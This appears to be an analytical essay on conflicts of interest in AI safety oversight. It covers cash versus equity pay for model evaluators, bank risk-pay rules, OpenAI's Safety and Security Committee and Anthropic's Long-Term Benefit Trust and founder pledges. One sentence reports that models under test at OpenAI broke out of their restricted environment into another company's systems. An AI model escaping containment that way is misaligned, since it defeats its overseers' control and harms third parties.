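A reader of Scholl's essay estimated in 2024 that large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. At the midpoint, that is about $567,000 in equity per person. Replacing that equity with cash would cost about $570 million a year for a thousand staff, or about $28 million for a team of 50 evaluators. OpenAI was reportedly losing $5 billion a year at the time, so these payments would have increased its losses by about 11% and 0.6%, respectively.

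Even these figures overstate the real expense of replacing equity with cash, since giving shares to staff dilutes the other shareholders. A listed company can sell the same shares to investors and give the evaluator the proceeds, which leaves its other shareholders in roughly the same position as if it had given the evaluator the shares. A start-up that is short of cash finds this harder.

It is harder to compensate evaluators for the chance that their equity would have grown in value. Four years of the cash replacement would come to about $2.3 million before tax, while the average Anthropic employee held equity worth about $43.9 million at the IPO price. The comparison uses hindsight, and early grants pull up the average, but recruits know about these fortunes and may want a premium for giving up the chance of one. Paying evaluators twice the value of the equity would raise the cost for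 50 people to about $57 million a year, still a tenth of the cost of replacing a thousand employees' equity with cash of equal value. People who join after an IPO receive shares at the market price and can expect less growth, so they might accept a smaller premium.

As of early December 2026, no leading AI company appears to have announced such terms for its evaluators. According to a second *Scoop* from Axios (2026), Anthropic sets pay through a standard process without negotiation, so a candidate who prefers cash probably can't bargain for it. Anthropic's interview question about its stock falling to zero is an inexpensive alternative, but candidates can work out which answer the interviewer wants. Some reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private interview coaching (Fortune, 2026).

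### How banks pay the staff who check risk

Banks have had a version of this problem for much longer. A trader may earn a bonus by taking risks that a risk officer is supposed to limit. If the officer's bonus depends on the trader's profits, she has a reason to allow those risks. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the Financial Stability Forum addressed this in its *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009). The Forum was an international group of financial authorities that soon became the Financial Stability Board. It wanted the pay of risk and financial control staff to be independent of the business areas they oversee, with no influence from people in those areas. It also wanted the pay to match the importance of the job, because low pay would attract weaker staff and undermine their authority.

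*Article 92 Remuneration policies*, part of the EU directive on bank supervision, similarly requires banks to pay control staff according to the objectives of their own function, regardless of how the business they monitor performs. A committee of the board, or the board itself, directly oversees the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. An AI company could copy both rules by basing an evaluator's bonus on the quality of her tests and keeping product managers out of her pay review.

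The banking rules don't require equity-free pay. Under *Article 94 Variable elements of remuneration*, performance-related pay depends partly on the bank's overall results. In a bank with many businesses, a risk officer who checks one trading desk may have little effect on those results. An AI company may earn most of its money from a few models, so the evaluator who tests the main one is checking the source of most of the company's value. Separating her pay from the business she checks would then mean paying her without shares in the company, which goes further than the banking rules.

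Ellul and Yerramilli studied risk control at the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index from five facts about each bank:

- whether its chief risk officer was an executive officer
- whether that person was among its five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any outside director on the board's risk committee had banking experience
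- whether that committee met more often than average

Banks that scored higher in 2006 entered the crisis with less exposure to risky mortgage securities and had a smaller share of bad loans during it. From 2000 to 2008, a one standard deviation rise in a bank's index was associated with a fall of 0.43 to 0.62 standard deviations in its risk the following year, depending on the measure. Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and hire stronger risk officers, so Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time and used older data to separate cause from effect. The result held up, though a change in a bank's culture could still account for some of it.

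The study supports high status and high pay for risk staff, but it doesn't test cash against equity, and its data predate the new pay rules. The chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives in only 19.5% of its yearly observations. *Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009), an earlier paper that the study cites, found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay. An AI company that moved its evaluators to cash but paid them less than its engineers would be ignoring the better-supported lesson from banking, which is to pay risk staff well.

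The Financial Stability Forum doubted that banks would reform pay voluntarily, because a bank that moved first could lose staff to its competitors. The same risk would be a serious obstacle to abolishing equity throughout an AI company, but it matters less for a team of 50 evaluators, whom the company can afford to overpay.

### Other forms of pay

Evaluators can be paid in cash or in other assets, such as a broad index fund, instead of company shares. The table uses invented figures for an evaluator with $4 million in each form of pay. As in the earlier exposure example, a "no" from the evaluator lowers the company's shares by 10% and the index fund by 0.5%.

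| Form of pay | Cost to her of a "no" | Cost to her of a wrong "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Company shares | $400,000 | Whatever the shares lose in the scandal |
| Cash | Nothing | Nothing |
| Broad index fund | $20,000 | A small loss |
| Deferred cash with clawback | Nothing | Some or all of the deferred cash |
| Windfall equity | Between nothing and $400,000 | Possibly everything |

An index fund lets the evaluator share in economic growth, which may make her easier to recruit. Most broad funds include large AI companies and chipmakers, so a fund that excludes them would be better. Scholl thinks people who influence risk assessment should ideally sell their other AI-related investments too, but he worries more about shares in their own employer, because they can affect the value of those shares much more.

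With deferred pay, the company withholds part of an evaluator's earnings for some years and pays them only if her judgments prove sound. A clawback lets it recover money already paid. These arrangements suit risks that become apparent within a few years, as bad loans often do. But if a company shelves a model on her advice, nobody finds out whether the model would have caused harm. Only her mistaken approvals can cost her money, so she has a hidden incentive to reject models. The employer also keeps control of money she has earned, the kind of power OpenAI had over departing staff. An outside trustee who held the money under fixed conditions would reduce that power.

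Specialists in bank pay have doubts about both clawbacks and deferred bonuses. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Implications of Bank Securitization and Executive Compensation* (2014) argues that clawbacks come too late, and are too drastic, to prevent transactions that threaten the financial system. After an AI catastrophe, a clawback would come even later. The economist Roman Inderst analysed a model of lending in which compulsory deferral of bonuses can either improve or worsen the quality of loans.

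Windfall equity, which came up in the discussion of Scholl's essay, would pay out only if the company, or the world, produced AI that safely brought enormous benefits. Ordinary shares are a weak safeguard, even though they become worthless if AI kills everyone. Suppose the evaluator with $4 million in shares cares only about money. Rejecting a model would leave her with $3.6 million, while approving it would leave her with $4 million unless it caused a disaster, so she would do better by approving any model with less than a 10% chance of causing one. Windfall equity would give her the same threshold if it lost a tenth of its value whenever her company delayed a release. But if it paid the same amount no matter when success came or which company achieved it, she would lose nothing by waiting and would have a reason to avoid even small risks.

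Someone would also have to decide, perhaps decades later, whether AI had turned out well. A company that profited from harmful products would argue that it had. Windfall equity pays nothing if society decides never to build the technology, so its holders still have an interest in building it eventually.

Another reader suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then awarding a huge prize. This would exclude anyone without other income, and those who remained might depend on backers with their own interests. For a small team of evaluators, a high cash salary seems the best of these options. It doesn't reward accuracy, but a company can add a modest bonus based on how well an evaluator's work holds up when other experts repeat a sample of her tests.

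### How cash pay can fail

Replacing evaluators' equity pay with cash does little to reduce their conflict of interest if they already own a lot of equity. An evaluator with the average Anthropic holding would lose about $4.4 million if its value fell 10%, and switching next year's $567,000 of equity to cash would reduce that loss by only about $57,000. People also bring shares from previous employers. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity but still held equity in OpenAI, a competitor, when he spoke to Axios. A company can detect this problem by comparing each evaluator's past grants with her current pay, and the solution is divestment.

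Evaluators may also treat the job as a step towards one that comes with equity, and try to please the teams they hope to join. It is a warning sign if evaluators regularly move into jobs with equity soon after giving favourable verdicts. A waiting period before such moves would weaken the incentive but would also make the evaluation job less attractive, so the company might have to pay evaluators more.

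Low status is harder to see in a payroll. Signs of it include good candidates turning the job down, evaluators earning less than the engineers whose models they test, and evaluators learning of a release date only after others have set it. Greenblatt's worry about group loyalty also applies. If colleagues see evaluators on cash contracts as outsiders, they may stop telling them about problems early, which would leave the evaluators with less evidence to judge.

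Finally, managers with shares may still make the decision. Ellul and Yerramilli recount that David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, tried to alert senior managers to the dangers of subprime loans before the financial crisis but couldn't restrain them. An AI company can at least make such cases visible by recording each evaluator's original recommendation, any later changes to it, and what the managers did. If managers repeatedly overrule warnings from evaluators on cash salaries, the managers' own equity is the most important conflict of interest.

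## Giving board and trust seats to people without equity

A company can limit the influence of managers' own equity by putting people without equity above them, either on the board or on a separate body that chooses the board. Boards hire and dismiss chief executives, so directors with no financial stake could in principle insist on a delay that everyone below them has a reason to resist. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built structures like this. At OpenAI, an attempt to dismiss the chief executive failed and the structure was redesigned, and the safety committee has since delayed some models. Anthropic's trust has chosen directors but, as far as outsiders can tell, has never had to confront the founders.

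### OpenAI's rule of 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board controlled both. According to the announcement, *OpenAI LP* (2019), only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary at the same time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts to investors and employees.

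On a board of seven with three stakeholders, for example, all seven would vote on ordinary business, but only the four without a stake would vote on a decision that involved a conflict, and three of them could settle it. The limit on stakeholders ensures that enough directors remain to decide after the others step aside. The weak point is that someone must first judge whether a decision involves a conflict. An early release pleases investors and may endanger the public, but a director with a stake could sincerely call it ordinary business. The announcement set out no procedure for settling such a disagreement.

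The rule also covered only stakes in OpenAI itself. Sam Altman held no equity directly in the company, so he counted as a director without a stake, even though he was its chief executive and had outside investments that its deals could affect.

### The dismissal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who came from outside the company, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist.

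At the time, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of OpenAI employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI that had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever signed it too. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had removed him left. According to Inside Philanthropy, D'Angelo is the only member of that board who still has a seat.

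The outside directors used their legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they couldn't make the decision last. OpenAI's value depended largely on its staff, who held equity, and on money and computing power from Microsoft, which had invested billions. Neither the staff nor Microsoft had a vote on the board, but together they could destroy the company. A rule about directors' stakes did not reduce that influence.

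It is hard to tell how much the share sale drove the revolt. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the board gave them very little explanation, which would have angered even staff without shares. The case is also less relevant to safety than people often assume, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. Employees would find it much easier to accept a delay to one model, for stated reasons, than the sudden loss of their chief executive. But a board that expects to use its powers should know when employees are due to sell shares and have an explanation ready for them.

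### The restructuring of 2025

When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, its for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns for shareholders. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and owned 26% of it at the time. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions.

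On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", according to the Delaware attorney general, quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. They must consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition critical of the change, notes that this duty covers every action and decision by members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The mission used to take priority over profit in everything the company did, but now does so only for safety and security. This leaves out matters such as lobbying, where mission and profit could also conflict.

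This duty restricts the reasons a director can act on, whereas the 2019 rule restricted who could vote. The duty makes it harder to argue openly in a meeting that a delay would cost too much. It probably does less to prevent motivated reasoning, because a director who wants a release to go ahead can come to believe that the mission requires it. OpenAI's mission makes this easy, since useful products can plausibly count as benefiting humanity.

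The SSC began in May 2024 as an advisory committee, and OpenAI (2024) listed Altman among its first members. It is now a committee of the Foundation's board and can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model meets the company's own standards for release. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group lacks this power because the chief executive can overrule it.

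Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but *Not For Private Gain* points out that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove them, as long as the other shareholders remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company when the restructuring closed, and employees and other investors held 47%. If every share carries one vote, reaching two thirds without the Foundation would take about nine tenths of the remaining votes, including Microsoft's. That would be difficult to organise, though the threat could still make a director cautious.

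A bigger problem is that the two boards consist almost entirely of the same people. At the restructuring, every Foundation director also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the SSC and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance. But if the company's directors neglect safety, the people who can replace them are mostly those same directors. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

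The Foundation itself also has a financial interest. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, so a safety decision that lowered the company's value by a tenth would cost it about $20 billion. That is 20 times the $1 billion minimum it planned to spend in its first year of large-scale grants. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the SSC towards speed. A director with no shares might still hesitate to take $20 billion away from medical research, so rules on personal holdings can't remove this conflict. The Foundation could reduce it by gradually selling its shares. It would keep control, because its power to appoint directors comes from a separate class of stock.

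### The committee's first year

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power comes from testimony in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that the committee's requests for more information before its final review had delayed models in many other cases, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority.

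This testimony shows that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Executives may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it has asked only for delays that did the company little harm. Two short delays to minor products would be weak evidence that the committee could hold back a flagship model while a competitor was about to release one.

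In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance with the 20 conditions. It counted the power to halt releases as a condition OpenAI had met, citing Kolter's testimony. It was much more critical of the resources behind that power. The committee consists of part-time board members, and the review found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

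The review found potential conflicts among new directors too. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards. OpenAI features both banks as customers on its website. A customer's chief executive may want new models quickly and on good terms, even if he owns no OpenAI shares. The conditions require a majority of independent directors, but the company's board decides which relationships compromise a director's judgment. The company easily meets this requirement under a narrow definition of independence, since Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. According to the review, it is unclear whether the company would meet it under a broader definition, because most directors are entangled with OpenAI's business or the wider industry.

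One of the review's complaints appears out of date. The conditions gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director, in addition to Kolter, serving only on the Foundation's board. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as a director and a member of the SSC. He has no vote on the company's board, so he seems to meet the requirement. He also advises a US government body that tests AI models, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and the Foundation should have disclosed in its announcement whether he kept any equity from that period, because the seat is meant to be independent of the company.

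Christiano's appointment gives the committee more expertise but no staff. Two part-time specialists can ask better questions than generalists, but they can't inspect thousands of test results themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of their restricted environment and into another company's systems. By September the public still didn't know whether the committee had heard about similar earlier failures.

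The conditions also require the company to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. OpenAI had not published a report by September, when the first was nearly due, and it isn't clear whether it has since. Not For Private Gain asked for the report to cover how the SSC had used its authority, how it learned of incidents and what resources it had. A report on grantmaking that left these out would satisfy few of the committee's critics. A short table of the models the committee reviewed, the delays it requested and the staff it employed would answer most of their questions without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

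### Anthropic's trust and share classes

Anthropic placed its people without equity one step further from management than OpenAI did. OpenAI's committee members are directors of the Foundation, which controls the company, and they can intervene in a particular release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) mainly chooses the directors who supervise the company.

According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust could elect one of five directors when Anthropic set it up in 2023, and this number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The trust now has the right to fill four of seven seats. It is legally a purpose trust, so its trustees manage it to achieve a stated aim rather than to enrich particular people.

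Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the company's shares began trading, kept the five classes of common stock set out in the first filing in October. Three of the classes carry votes but no claim on the company's money.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share on general matters | Yes |
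| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust's majority and the founders' majority apply to different votes. The trust picks four directors, and the founders can pick the other three. On general matters, public shareholders can't outvote the founders, however many shares they buy. The founders decide by majority how to vote the only Class F share, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If they can't agree, its votes generally follow the proportions in which Class A shareholders vote.

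The Class F share itself has no financial value, but its holders also own very valuable ordinary shares, most of which they have pledged to give away. They have the largest financial exposure of anyone at Anthropic. The structure gives them a permanent say over three seats and most shareholder resolutions, and the trust exists to balance that influence.

An empty seat can upset this balance. In October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of the founders, and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's charter before the IPO, notes that the chief executive, Dario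 Amodei, could break a tie. His side would have won a three-to-three split, even though the trust had the formal right to choose a majority. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the fourth seat.

### Trustees and the directors they choose

The trust is meant to have five financially disinterested trustees. According to Anthropic, trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The founders helped select the first group. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said their involvement could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

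By October 2026 the chair was Neil Buddy Shah, a global health expert and former managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The other trustees were Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist whose arrival was reported that month by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, and one seat was empty. The prospectus lists AI safety among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of these four made a career in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the LTBT as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its members would need help to judge a disputed safety test, though they probably know how to judge a chief executive.

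Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements that "insulate the Trustees from financial interest" in the company. Paying trustees a fixed cash fee is compatible with that, but letting managers raise or withhold the fee each year would not be, especially when trustees serve short terms. Publishing the fee and who sets it would let outsiders check whether managers control it.

Trustees must be disinterested, but the directors they elect may hold Anthropic shares. This matters because the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI notes, citing the prospectus. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it can do so mainly through the board. The board's role is also uncertain, since Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement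 for managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

When a release is in dispute, the trustees have no shares and no direct say. The directors have a say and may have shares, and the chief executive has a great many shares and most likely makes the first decision. Without changing the charter, the trustees could give people without shares more say by electing only directors who agree to hold no Anthropic equity and take their fees in cash.

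Anthropic's directors also have more freedom than OpenAI's to consider money. OpenAI's directors must set shareholders' interests aside in safety decisions, while Anthropic's, as directors of a public benefit corporation, must balance shareholders' financial interests with the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. An Anthropic director could openly argue that a delay would be too expensive and still fulfill their legal duties.

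### Who can override the trust

Anthropic's structure contains several checks on the trustees, though not all the documents that would settle their exact limits are public. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, one check applies to one of the trust's four directors, who has "designated" status. When the trust nominates that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees. If the board and the staff both oppose the trustees, the trustees can therefore count on only three of seven seats.

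Abolishing the trust's power is harder. Under the charter in force before the IPO, loops found, converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several share classes. But the trust agreement is a separate, private document. In the Harvard forum's account, the trust's outside lawyers describe how a sufficiently large majority of stockholders can amend the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the IPO filing that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the trust to control Anthropic in practice only once enough founders have left.

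Suppose, for illustration, that amending the trust required three quarters of the votes in a general vote. The founders would already hold 50.1% and would need another 24.9 points, or about half of everyone else's votes. Outside shareholders who opposed the trust could not amend it without the founders' support.

It makes sense to have some kind of override, because trustees who choose their own successors could become careless or pursue aims that nobody else shares, and a company can't easily correct them if they answer to no one. However, Anthropic has given much of this check to employees. The Class E shares they vote have no financial value, but they have a great deal of other equity at stake. At OpenAI in 2023, staff with equity overturned the decision of outside directors by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also have a legal vote on certain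 matters.

Employees may still be better judges than shareholders. Many joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and they know far more about its models than outside investors do. They might side with the trust against the founders. But their vote can't replace the judgment of people without a financial interest, because nearly all the employees who vote will have one.

### Do directors' shares affect their oversight?

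Nobody has studied whether equity changes how directors oversee AI safety. The closest evidence concerns audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its outside auditor. When a company finds serious errors in its published accounts, it has to issue a restatement. Restatements give researchers a public record of failed oversight, and no similar record exists for AI safety.

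*Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements* (Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson, 2008) compared about 150 companies that had restated their accounts with a similar number of matched companies that had not. The companies with restatements tended to give their audit committee members more stock options. A plausible reason is that option holders gain when the share price rises but lose nothing more once it falls below the exercise price, so flattering accounts offer them more upside than downside. But fast-growing companies may both grant more options and make more accounting mistakes. Matching reduces this problem but does not remove it, because two companies in the same industry can have very different cultures.

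An experiment avoids the problem by assigning the pay. Magilke, Mayhew and Pike (2009), in *Are Independent Audit Committee Members Objective?*, had students play audit committee members in simulated markets under three pay schemes. Students whose pay depended on the current share price preferred accounts that made the company look too good. Those who would receive stock-based pay in the future preferred accounts that made it look too bad, as expected, since they gained from a low price now and a high one later. Those with no stock-based pay were the most objective. Students in a laboratory have no reputation to protect, so experienced directors might behave better. But the experiment does show equity causing bias, and the direction of the bias depended on the timing of the pay. A director who is about to receive a new grant of shares could therefore have a different bias from one who is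 about to sell.

*Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements* (Abbott, Parker and Peters, 2004) compared 88 companies that had restated their accounts with 88 that had not. Restatements were less common where the committee consisted entirely of independent directors, met at least four times a year and included a financial expert. This fits the criticism of OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements better than a focus on shares alone, because regular work and relevant knowledge appear to help as well as independence.

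Directors without equity can still lose their board seats and reputations, which weakens one argument for giving them equity, that people with nothing at stake may not try very hard. *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors* (Srinivasan, 2005) followed 409 companies that had restated their earnings. Within three years, 48% of directors had left at companies that had overstated their earnings, compared with 33% at companies with similar performance and 18% where the restatement was technical. Directors of the overstating companies also lost about a quarter of their seats on other boards. These losses followed failures that had become public, and reputation gives little protection against harm that stays hidden.

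The problem is probably worse in AI than in accounting. False accounts eventually hurt shareholders, so a director who holds shares for the long term has some reason to prevent them. Most of the harm from a dangerous model may fall on people outside the company, which gives a director with shares less reason to be careful. A company has few directors, so paying them all in cash would cost very little, and the evidence is strong enough to justify the expense. Options are the worst choice because directors who hold them gain more from a rise in the share price than they lose from a fall.

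### A checklist for seats without equity

A board member or trustee without shares can protect the public only if the seat provides some practical means to do so. The table shows how the two bodies do on five tests.

| Test | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The Foundation can see the company's research, models and staff; the SSC's chair observes board meetings | Advance notice of certain major board actions |
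| Staff | No public evidence of dedicated staff | Not publicly known |
| Tenure | Lasts only while the member keeps a Foundation seat | One-year terms |
| Power to stop | Can halt a release | No direct power; can replace most directors |
| Protection from removal | Partial | Trustees choose their successors, but others can change the trust's powers |

OpenAI's committee has better access to information and more power to stop a release. It can ask for data before a launch, and Kolter's testimony suggests that it does. However, its clearest power is over releases, and a model can cause harm while the company is still training or testing it. The committee also oversees development, but OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the committee's approval rights, so outsiders can't tell whether it could stop a training run. A body with this job should be able to act at every stage where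 the company itself has identified a serious risk.

The trust's power to replace directors is strong but slow and blunt. Replacing a majority of the board over a single release would cause a crisis, and the model might already be in use by the time the new directors had read the evidence. The trust would be more useful in ordinary disputes if it could order a short delay while an independent expert reviewed the evidence. To know when to order one, it would need to hear about dangerous test results as well as major corporate actions.

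Staff are the cheapest item on the list. A few analysts reporting to the committee or the trust could read the test results and prepare questions. The company's managers should not be able to dismiss them. If the company lends its own employees instead, they will usually hold equity and will return to colleagues whose work they have criticised.

Longer terms would help the trustees more than the SSC's members. A trustee who has to seek reappointment every year may avoid a fight with colleagues, and a new trustee may spend most of the first term learning how the company works. A single nonrenewable term of four or five years would remove the need to please anyone to stay.

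Kolter and Christiano do not sit on OpenAI's commercial board, so shareholders cannot remove them from it. Their position depends on the other Foundation directors, nearly all of whom do sit on that board. At Anthropic, the founders and employees are most likely to use their power against the trust just after a safety decision that has cost them money. A mandatory wait of several months between such a decision and any vote to weaken the trust would give people time to calm down and evidence about the model time to emerge.

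## Pledging equity to charity

Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have the largest financial exposure at the company, have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy. The pledges are worth $112 billion in total at the IPO price of $83 a share, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). A founder who makes such a pledge still takes part in decisions about risk, so the pledge can reduce a conflict of interest only by changing how much the founder wants the share price to rise.

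Dario Amodei announced the founders' pledge in a January 2026 essay about the risks of AI. *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reports that he feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and thought rich people had an obligation to help prevent it. The founders didn't offer the pledge as a way to remove their bias, so it would be unfair to call it a failure for leaving them biased, but it would also be wrong to assume that it makes them impartial.

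### What the founders promised

In its IPO filing, the S-1, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that they aren't legally binding and that the founders haven't settled when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. Other very rich people have made similar promises and been slow to keep them. Fore notes that critics of the Giving Pledge, whose signers promise to give away most of their wealth, complain that most signers have yet to do so.

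The founders pledged a fraction of their shares rather than a sum of money, so the value of the pledge follows the share price. In January, Forbes put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, which made the pledge worth roughly $21 billion. By October, it was worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A month later, it was worth $112 billion.

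Outsiders will have to wait to see whether the founders keep their word. The founders are under a lockup, an agreement not to sell shares for a set time after an IPO, which lasts up to 365 days from the prospectus of 18 November 2026. It could end earlier, once Anthropic has reported its third-quarter 2027 results, and the founders may be able to sell a portion of their shares around the 180-day mark in mid-May 2027. Most other holders have a lockup of up to 180 days, which could end sooner, after the first-quarter results.

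### The employee match and the Public Benefit Fund

About half of Anthropic's employees pledge shares too. Canelakes reports that the company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for each that newer staff pledge. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion at $95 a share, which would bring in about $53 billion of matching stock. These figures imply that roughly two thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the higher rate. The company pays the match in non-voting Class N stock. Other shareholders bear the cost, as Weinberg pointed out before the IPO in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

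The third channel is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which the company contributed 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the total, worth about $70 billion at the IPO price. The fund could make large donations to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out because of AI. It has no timetable for either. Anthropic has ruled out spending the fund's shares on lobbying or political giving.

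Of the three, only the employees' pledges appear to bind the people who made them. One Anthropic employee says they made a legally binding pledge of half their equity, the most that the company's match covered. The founders can still change their minds, and until they give their shares away, they own them and decide when to sell. The Public Benefit Fund is harder to classify because Anthropic has transferred the shares but still controls the entity that holds them. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic has promised to publish more about how the fund will be governed.

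The founders would lose very little power by giving the shares away. They hold their 50.1% of general votes through a separate company, and a founder remains a member of it by keeping 2% of the Class A shares they had at the IPO, as Sataua explains. A founder could give away 98% of those shares and still help decide how to cast the votes.

### How a pledge changes the incentive

Suppose someone holds equity worth E and pledges a share p of it to charity. They still have a personal interest in the part they keep. They may also care about the part they plan to give away, though perhaps less than about their own money. If w is the weight they put on a donated dollar compared with a dollar of their own, the amount they have at stake is:

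**stake = (1 − p)E + w × pE**

If 80% of the founders' equity is worth $112 billion, all of it is worth $140 billion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found that the seven hold nearly identical stakes of about 240 million shares, so each stake was worth about $20 billion at the IPO price. Each founder would keep $4 billion and give away $16 billion. If the shares fell by 30%, each would personally lose $1.2 billion, and their planned gifts would shrink by $4.8 billion.

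| Weight on a donated dollar (w) | Stake in a 30% fall | Reduction due to the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.2 billion | 80% |
| 0.25 | $2.4 billion | 60% |
| 0.5 | $3.6 billion | 40% |
| 1 | $6 billion | None |

A founder who cares about the gifts as much as about their own wealth has as much at stake after pledging equity to charity as before. The pledge therefore reduces the conflict of interest most for a founder who doesn't care what happens to the donated money, but such a founder is unlikely to pledge voluntarily.

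Falls of this size happen. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. That drop reduced the value of each founder's holding by about $5.7 billion, of which $4.6 billion had been promised to charity.

The employee match can make a conflict of interest worse. The evaluator in the earlier examples has $4 million in company shares, so she loses $400,000 if they fall by 10%. If she pledges half of them and the company matches her 3-for-1, she keeps $2 million and her chosen charities are due to receive $8 million in shares. The same fall would then cost her $200,000 and the charities $800,000. Her total stake is larger than before if she values a donated dollar at more than 25 cents of her own. With a 1-for-1 match, the threshold is 50 cents. Anthropic could avoid this by paying the match for its risk evaluators in cash, or in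 a fund that holds no AI companies.

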